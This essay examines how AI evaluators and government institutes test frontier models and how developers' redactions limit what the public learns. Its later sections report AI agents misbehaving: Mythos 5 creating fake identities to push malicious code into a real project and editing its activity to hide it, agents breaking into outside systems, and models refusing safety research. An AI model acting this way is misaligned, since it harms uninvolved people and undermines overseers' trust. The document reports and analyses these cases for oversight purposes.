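Some redactions matter little. Sato, who works at METR, listed what was cut from its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report. Sato wrote that none of these cuts had affected METR's conclusions.

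Transluce's agreement also bans it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one of them. This is a serious restriction, because some of the worst behaviour so far has come from models that were never available to customers, such as the internal prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Under a similar ban, METR could have published very little about that attack.

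Developers may also ask for a delay so they can fix a problem before attackers read about it. Software security researchers have long worked this way, often with a limit of about 90 days. OpenAI includes "responsible disclosure periods" in the protocols for its embedded assessments. A delay makes sense if an evaluator finds a hole in the company's monitoring, but less so if it finds that a model misleads users, who could protect themselves sooner if they knew. A delay also needs a fixed limit, because otherwise a developer could block a report indefinitely by leaving the problem unfixed.

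OpenAI's protocols also cover "employee discussions and attestation". Attestation is the developer's formal confirmation of what its staff told an evaluator. Suppose an engineer says that someone reviews every serious alert within an hour. If the company confirms this, it can't later call the remark a misunderstanding. But if an evaluator could use only confirmed statements, the company could keep an inconvenient remark out of the evaluation by declining to confirm it.

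Attestation works better for facts than for judgements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the company's recent speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. A single statement from the company would have hidden this disagreement, which was useful evidence of how uncertain the answer was.

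Evaluators can accept some of these controls and still insist on telling readers about them. Apollo Research called this right an "essential" part of its pilot with OpenAI. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, and it can disclose whether redactions meaningfully affected them. If it disputes a redaction, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go straight to the committee. The committee will also get the unredacted findings.

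### Why readers should distrust silence

Telling readers about a redaction may be useful even if they can't see what the developer removed. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom gave a reason to think so in separate papers in 1981. They studied sellers who know the quality of their product and can prove it, but don't have to. If buyers know that a seller has this information, they will assume the worst when the seller keeps quiet, so sellers with good news disclose it.

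Suppose an evaluator privately gives ten companies safety scores of 10, 20 and so on up to 100. Each company can publish its score or withhold it, but can't publish a false one. Readers know that all ten have scores, and assume that any company withholding its score has the average of the withheld scores.

| Round | Scores not yet published | What readers assume about a silent company | Who gains by publishing |
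|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 100 | 55 | Companies with 60 to 100 |
| 2 | 10 to 50 | 30 | Companies with 40 and 50 |
| 3 | 10 to 30 | 20 | The company with 30 |
| 4 | 10 and 20 | 15 | The company with 20 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | Nobody |

If a group of companies have unequal scores and none has published, the best company scores above the group's average, so it gains by publishing. That lowers the average for the rest, which gives the next company a reason to publish too. This continues, without any law requiring disclosure, until only the worst company has not published, and readers can work out its score anyway.

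The argument fails if readers can't tell who is withholding a score, a problem that the accounting researcher Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. Suppose there are ten more companies that the evaluator never tested. They would have had the same average score of 55, and readers can't distinguish them from tested companies that keep quiet. The companies with scores of 50 or more still publish, but then the process stops. The silent group now contains the ten untested companies and the four with scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40, so readers assume a score of

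(10 × 55 + 10 + 20 + 30 + 40) / 14 ≈ 46.4

The company that scored 40 would look worse if it published its score, so it doesn't. The one that scored 10 benefits most, because readers treat it as though it had scored 46. If the evaluator published a list of the companies it had tested, even without scores, readers could tell the two groups apart, and the four could no longer blend in with the others.

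Companies may also have an honest reason to keep quiet. In 1983 Robert Verrecchia, another accounting researcher, added the harm that disclosure can do to a company, such as by giving useful information to competitors. If publishing hurt each of the original ten companies as much as losing 22 points, those with scores of 10 to 50 would stay silent. Readers would assume each silent company had scored 30, the group's average. The company with 50 would therefore stay silent, because publishing would leave it with the equivalent of 28. Readers would be right to think less of silent companies on average, but they would underrate the company with 50.

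Disclosing the conditions on publication is most useful when it shows that the developer removed something, how much it mattered and why it was removed. Readers who don't know that something is missing have no reason to be suspicious. If that is all they know, they may be too suspicious of a company that is protecting a real secret.

### How METR put together the *Frontier Risk Report*

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

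Until a company had approved any of that information, it could withdraw without METR telling anyone. This closely matches the example with the ten untested companies. A company that disliked its private report could have left, and readers would have assumed it had never taken part. The four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether another company started and dropped out.

The companies could also redact or anonymise their information. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admitted was subjective. It removed some interesting details that supported its main claims and did not mention this where they would have appeared in the report.

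METR also disclosed that it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the core assessment. Careful authors routinely cut weak claims, so this may have done little harm. But METR linked these choices to its need for good relationships with companies, and readers can't check whether it was equally strict with weak claims that favoured the companies.

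METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. This may have made it easier for the companies to take part, but it removed one of their reasons to disclose more. Grossman and Milgrom argue that a company publishes good news to stand out from the others. If readers can't use the report to compare companies, one with unusually good monitoring gains little by letting METR describe that monitoring in detail.

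METR stands by its conclusions, and wrote that future assessments should set clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public. It had already improved on earlier arrangements in which companies approved some of its reports. When it next reported on Anthropic, it had a stronger right to tell readers about redactions and much more to say about them.

### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

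That assessment was about how much AI is speeding up AI research. If AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help even more, progress could become too fast for safety work and government oversight to keep up. Developers have the best evidence on the size of this speedup, and much of that evidence is commercially valuable.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report did not adequately support it. METR relied partly on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It criticised the small sample and wording of Anthropic's staff survey, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also warned that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

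Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company reported that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident in this judgement than before, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. A test saturates when models solve nearly all of it and it can no longer measure their improvement.

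METR also read a private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that the overall factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing this as roughly two rather than less than two.

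The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, and the company had some reason to think the true figure was lower. But Anthropic had left out how close its estimate was to 2, so a reader who saw only "not yet by a factor of 2" could have imagined 1.3 as easily as 1.97. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed how much the 186-page document revealed, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

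The difference matters because Anthropic uses a factor of two in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic will have crossed one threshold when capabilities are improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI's automation of research, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

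METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 5 November 2026, 16 weeks after the end of the period the report covered. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

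METR published its own measurements the same day. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR didn't ask for access to the unreleased models and didn't get it.

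The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's successive models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to choose which models to include and make assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to tests than its rivals'.

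METR also drew on its interviews and other internal data. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. They were confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train the models was not the cause.

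| | Period | Finding on speed | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report | Up to 15 July | AI makes research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two | The statement, without the private estimate |
| Anthropic's private report | Up to 15 July | The best estimate is just below two, and a higher factor is plausible | Nothing until METR described it in November |
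| METR's reading of the private report | Up to 15 July | One indicator implies 1.97 | The figure and METR's criticism of the public wording |
| METR's own assessment | October | Progress is about twice as fast as before, and the rise in test scores is 1.9 times as fast | The conclusions and test scores, but not most of the key evidence |

The private report and METR's assessment differ in more than who wrote them. METR's assessment came three months later, so Anthropic may really have sped up. The two figures also measure different things. Anthropic estimated how much faster its research was than it would have been without AI, while METR compared the company's current progress with its past progress.

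If AI caused 80% of the rise in the rate of progress from 1 to 1.9, progress without AI would now be 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18 times the old rate. AI would then be multiplying the rate of progress by 1.9 / 1.18, or about 1.6. The true effect could be larger, because the old rate already included some help from AI. But METR's finding that progress had roughly doubled doesn't prove that Anthropic was wrong to put AI's contribution below two.

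It is also unclear whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold in its policy. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks it has. Shortly before METR published, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. However, the threshold compares progress with the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much, and METR's comparison period may have been unusually slow. A faster comparison period would give a factor below 1.9.

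A ban on publishing results about internal models would also have removed evidence of sustained acceleration from the assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the released models could explain their scores by a single jump with the Mythos model, followed by progress at the old rate. The results for newer internal models made that explanation much less plausible. Including them also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

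### What Anthropic redacted and why

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions freely, but the assessment discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR had secured the right to tell readers this, and to tell them whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. The assessment includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

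According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence METR could not describe included important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some of METR's most important conclusions therefore have little published evidence to support them. For example, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't check this finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for thinking AI caused most of the current acceleration are also missing.

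Anthropic said it wanted to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's responsible scaling officer, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa reports that he conceded outsiders could check less of METR's work without the missing details, but said those details had commercial value and might help rival labs speed up.

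Anthropic has a good reason for at least some of the redactions. If it has found a more efficient way to train models, publishing the details would help its competitors and could speed up the whole industry, which is the danger METR was investigating. A reader who worries most about the pace of AI might therefore want Anthropic to keep those details secret.

But Anthropic alone decided which information met that description, and its contractual right covered any non-public information, whether or not it would help a rival. It was also preparing to sell shares, which gave it other interests in what the public learned. Evidence that the pace of AI progress is doubling might please investors and alarm regulators. Grossman and Milgrom's argument assumes everyone agrees on what counts as bad news, so in this case readers can't tell from the redactions alone which conclusion the hidden evidence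 supports.

Mowshowitz reads METR's report as implying that the test scores are only the part of the case METR was allowed to present, and that the full case is stronger. That is plausible, because METR had seen the redacted evidence before it settled on "about twice". But METR also wrote that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about it. An outside expert who saw the same evidence might reach a different figure.

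METR thought the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, and that figure reached many people who would never read about the problem with the redactions. The finding is narrower than AP's report, since it concerns well-specified tasks and has a wide range of uncertainty.

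Readers also learned that, midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this, so there was no finding to redact. If METR had published only its results, nobody outside would have known that Anthropic had dropped the check.

### Checking evidence that has to stay secret

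Charnock and colleagues recommend giving developers only a narrowly defined right to remove sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control, so the developer couldn't cut a finding because it was unfavourable, and would tell readers whether any redaction was material to its conclusions. METR's agreement with Anthropic already met this last condition, but allowed much broader redactions.

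An independent reviewer could also check the redactions against the developer's stated reason for them. Evaluators don't always do this, even when they can see the private evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, but that METR had not reviewed whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. A second evaluator could read the complete text and publish what share of the redactions protected trade secrets. The developer would have to trust one more organisation with those secrets, but readers would no longer depend entirely on the developer's own account of why it redacted the text.

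Another option is to give the full report to a body that can act on it, as Transluce will do with OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The committee oversees OpenAI for the foundation's board, so this helps internal oversight more than public trust. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to obtain the full METR report, by subpoena if necessary. Legislators could then question Anthropic about the evidence, though every additional reader makes a leak more likely.

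Redactions could also expire. A training method that gives a company an advantage may be common knowledge a year later. If Anthropic had agreed to reconsider each redaction after twelve months, outsiders could eventually have checked METR's reasoning. This check would come too late for decisions about the current models, but it would show whether to trust METR's judgement next time.

Delaying publication matters more as progress speeds up. If METR's estimate is right, a 90-day delay now covers about as much progress in Anthropic's models as a 171-day delay did before October 2025.

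Companies could also commit in advance to claims that an evaluator can confirm or reject in public without revealing the evidence. Apollo Research proposes building embedded assessments around developers' safety claims in this way. Anthropic's claim of "not yet by a factor of 2" was specific enough for METR to criticise, even though readers couldn't see most of the data, whereas a vaguer claim such as "AI helps our researchers" would not have been.

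However, an evaluator can reject a claim only if there is an accepted way to test it. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies rarely make such structured claims, and that nobody has settled on methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. She thinks safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on experts' unexplained judgements. By her argument, a company may learn from a confidential assessment that it has a problem, but the assessment does little to help other researchers check whether the assessor measured the right thing.

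## Testing by government institutes

Governments already have ways to handle secret evidence and don't depend on AI developers' fees, so a state institute is an obvious candidate to check what private evaluators can't publish. But the two best-known institutes, in Britain and the United States, can't force a developer to hand over an unreleased model, and both answer to governments with their own interests in the AI industry.

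The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The British government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It isn't a regulator, so it can't block a release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also began in 2023 as an AI Safety Institute and took its current name in 2025. It belongs to NIST, the standards agency within the Department of Commerce. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* points out that CAISI still lacks permanent legal standing, so an administration could close it more easily than an agency created by Congress.

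### How the institutes obtain models

Both institutes get unreleased models through voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic made agreements with the American institute in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then the government had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the president's AI action plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The new agreements cover tests before and after release. Developers may supply versions with some or all safeguards removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

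The American tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. An interagency group called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) carries them out under CAISI's oversight. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the administration did not disclose the details of its agreements with the companies. Outsiders therefore don't know how much time CAISI gets with a model, or whether it may tell the public that a company has withheld one.

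The fullest description of this kind of work comes from a developer, OpenAI. Its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how AISI began attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models and internal policy guidance, and let it read the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. OpenAI also switched off some protections so that AISI could test others separately, and stopped its systems from banning AISI's accounts.

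The two teams met about once a week. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded by changing its products, its enforcement and the training of its filters. AISI judged that the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, developing an attack that worked against the whole system required sophisticated methods and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished.

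CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a person's behalf, and found two new security flaws. CAISI at first thought attackers couldn't use them, but when it combined them with another kind of attack, the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the agent's session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

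These tests were useful and made OpenAI's customers safer. However, both institutes reported flaws that OpenAI wanted to fix and could fix easily. A finding that warranted a six-month delay would be a harder test of the arrangement. OpenAI also chose which parts of the work to describe.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes some studies itself. In one, it tested whether four models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. AISI found no confirmed sabotage, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the research. It warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that the tests might not catch this.

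### What a state knows and can't publish

Suppose a model gives a long answer about how to build a nuclear weapon. A university evaluator can see that it sounds expert but can't check whether it is right, because the relevant facts are classified. A government physicist with access to those facts can check it. An intelligence agency may also know which software weaknesses hostile states already exploit, so it can judge whether a model's hacking skills would give those states anything new. CAISI's agreements allow it to test models in classified environments, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

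The physicist can't publish the check, however, or even explain which part of the answer was wrong. The developer may get enough detail to fix the problem, and officials may get an assessment of the threat. The public gets only what remains after the government removes state and commercial secrets. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, but it has published full reports on only a few.

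The US government has since moved further towards secret testing. In June 2026, the president signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. The order explicitly avoids creating a licence or any other compulsory approval. It puts the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cyber defence agency in charge. NIST is only consulted, and the order does not mention CAISI.

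Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House postponed a signing ceremony in May over concerns that the order could hurt American competitiveness, and that the final version gave the government 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House decided in August not to publish the framework for these reviews.

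Some of the secrecy makes sense, since a published hacking test would help developers train for it and might also help attackers. But the government could publish the procedure without the test questions. Until it does, outsiders can't check whether the NSA applies the same threshold to every company. Readers of METR's assessment of Anthropic at least learned that important evidence was missing, whereas the public may not know that a classified evaluation took place.

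### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the president and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control. Each company should:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from breaking into other systems;
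- have an internal team check that this monitoring works and that problems get fixed;
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the work and receive the auditors' reports.

The Accord creates no legal duties, though its text leaves room to turn the steps into law later. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies had already taken some of the steps or promised to. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, told them that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

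Government testers have no part in the four layers. Each company hires its own auditor, who reports to a committee of that company's board. Gujarat's factories also picked and paid their own pollution auditors, with poor results. An independent board committee may be stricter than a factory manager, but the Accord still leaves the choice of auditor to the company.

The two-page text had no deadlines, but the companies agreed some in December with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline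 for the auditors to finish their work. The deadlines became public on 3 December, leaving the companies four weeks to hire from a small number of qualified auditors.

The task force has been firmer about incidents. When it began work in October, it told companies to report them and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). However, the commitments under the Accord remain voluntary.

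### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, so it doesn't have to rely on companies' voluntary cooperation. It can require a provider (the company that puts a model on the market) to supply documents. If these don't settle whether the provider is following the law, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also evaluate a model to investigate serious risks across the EU. It may ask for access through an API or other technical means, including the source code.

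After a bad finding, the Commission can order the provider to reduce the risk, or restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider for refusing access, so a provider can't avoid a bad result by keeping the evaluators out.

| | AISI | CAISI | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
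| Basis for access to unreleased or internal material | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | The AI Act, for models within its scope |
| If a developer refuses | AISI can test only what is public | CAISI can test only what is public | The Commission can fine it |
| Main subjects | Dangerous capabilities, safeguards and alignment | National security risks, and comparisons with Chinese models | Compliance with the Act and serious risks across the EU |
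| Power after a bad finding | Advice to the developer and ministers | Advice to the developer and other agencies | Orders, market restrictions and fines |

The Commission has yet to show how well it can use these powers. It will have to compete for the few people who can examine a frontier model. AISI cannot compel anyone, but it has had years of practice at testing such models.

The first big cases may involve the AI agents that broke into outside systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* reported that by mid-October 2026 the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both as soon as that month. The Commission had therefore made no finding against either company by then.

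Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover the incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. This argument looks strongest for the OpenAI prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, which the company never meant to release. It is weaker for models that customers could already use, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved. The Commission could also treat the incidents as evidence of how each company manages the risks of the models it sells. If the lawyers are right, the Commission's powers would be weakest over internal models.

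### National competition and the Chinese models

CAISI's most detailed public reports since its name changed have been about Chinese models. Its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) compared three models from DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so CAISI downloaded them and ran the models on its own servers without needing an agreement with the company.

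The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI also found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.

When CAISI tested security using a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their tasks. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

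Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, presented the report as proof that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Eric Hartford, who develops open models, replied in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) that CAISI had found no backdoor, spyware or transfer of data to China, and that anyone can run the models on their own computers. His criticism applies more to Lutnick's conclusion than to CAISI's measurements, because a model can be easy to misuse without secretly sending data anywhere.

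CAISI's choice of tests is a bigger problem. It counted narratives that suit Beijing but not ones that suit Washington. A company's own service may also include filters that downloaded weights lack, so comparing the two can measure the service as well as the model. Still, outsiders can download the same DeepSeek models and repeat much of the work. Researchers at Cisco, a networking company that sells AI security products, had already reported that an earlier DeepSeek model failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts. CAISI's broad finding that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak is probably right.

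CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It described the model as China's most capable at the time of its release but behind the leading American models. It also found heavy censorship in the model's Chinese answers and much less in English, which is useful for buyers who might otherwise have tested it only in English.

CAISI was independent of DeepSeek and Moonshot in the ISO/IEC sense, since neither company had any control over it. Its impartiality is more doubtful, because it belongs to a government that wants American companies to win. CAISI also publishes detailed unfavourable results on Chinese models, while its results on American ones mostly stay between the government and the developer. This can give a lopsided picture even if every published number is accurate. The Commission will face similar suspicion if it penalises two American companies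 while the EU is trying to build up its own AI industry.

### Changes of government and developers' goodwill

A government can change its policy on testing much faster than a university or charity usually does. In October 2023 President Biden signed an order that imposed testing and reporting requirements on AI developers. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*. When Lutnick renamed the American institute that year, he presented the change as a move away from using national security as a pretext for regulation. By May 2026 the same administration was signing new testing agreements.

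The institute's leadership has also been unstable. SecureWorld reports that Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the job of director after four days. Having worked for an AI developer can become a political problem in Washington as well as a conflict of interest.

AISI has kept its government's support for longer but still needs developers to cooperate. By early September 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). A month earlier, AISI had published an embarrassing report about the previous version. The timing doesn't prove that the report was the reason. But Anthropic was free to skip the test, which gives AISI a reason to be tactful.

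### The state as customer

Governments also buy AI, and their interests as buyers may differ from their interests as safety testers. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began when the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The majority accepted that the company's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

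The Pentagon and CAISI are separate bodies, and there is no sign that the dispute changed a test result. But safety evaluators examine a developer's control over how people use its model, and the Pentagon treated this control as a danger. AI Law Wiki reports that in May, when CAISI announced its new agreements, the White House was considering an order to stop companies from interfering with the government's use of AI.

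The dispute also makes "voluntary" harder to interpret. Anthropic signed the White House Accord four days after the appeals court ruled against it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is a vice-chair of the task force that oversees the Accord. A company in that position may cooperate with testers because it wants their help, or because annoying the government again would be too risky. It may also share less if it fears that one part of the government will pass its admissions to another.

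### When AISI's own test went wrong

In July 2026, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where AI agents try to solve security challenges. It ran seven models 122 times in total. To measure the models' full capabilities, AISI gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, as was common practice among evaluators.

From 25 July, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour, and AISI published an account a week later.

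The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). If the two models had been equally prone to this and the runs independent, the chance of a split at least this unfavourable to Mythos 5 would have been just under 2%. But the runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The nine runs may therefore contain fewer than nine separate decisions to attack. The other five models did nothing similar in their 44 runs, about nine each. That is weak reassurance, since a model with a 25% chance of misbehaving in each run would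 still have about an 8% chance of behaving well in all nine.

AISI accepted part of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look unsolvable to the agent unless it went beyond the task. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need that instruction. AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the test live, and admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. It has since promised tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that every task has a proper solution.

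Some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed, so the mistakes don't explain all of the misbehaviour. The agents used their internet access in a way that AISI didn't expect, but they hadn't escaped from anything, because AISI had allowed that access on purpose.

### Two accounts of the same incident

Anthropic first responded that the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about evaluating capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In late August, it pointed out that AISI had provided internet access deliberately, unlike the testers in Anthropic's own incidents.

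On 23 October AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of the model's behaviour. By then they agreed on many points, including that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested. Anthropic, which examined all nine transcripts, no longer treated the incident mainly as a problem of test design. Its *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

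Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the July incident in a simulation for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the test. This happened to be true in the replays, but the reasons it gave were invalid, as they had been in the original incident. The model also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that telling the model that the target was a real person with no part in the test did not lower the rate of attacks.

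These results weaken the reassuring explanation that the model would have behaved well if it had understood the situation. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in other companies' models, though less often. They advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously as evidence even when a model writes that it is in a simulation. In September, Anthropic had reached a similar view of its own incidents, admitting that it had relied too much on what Claude had written.

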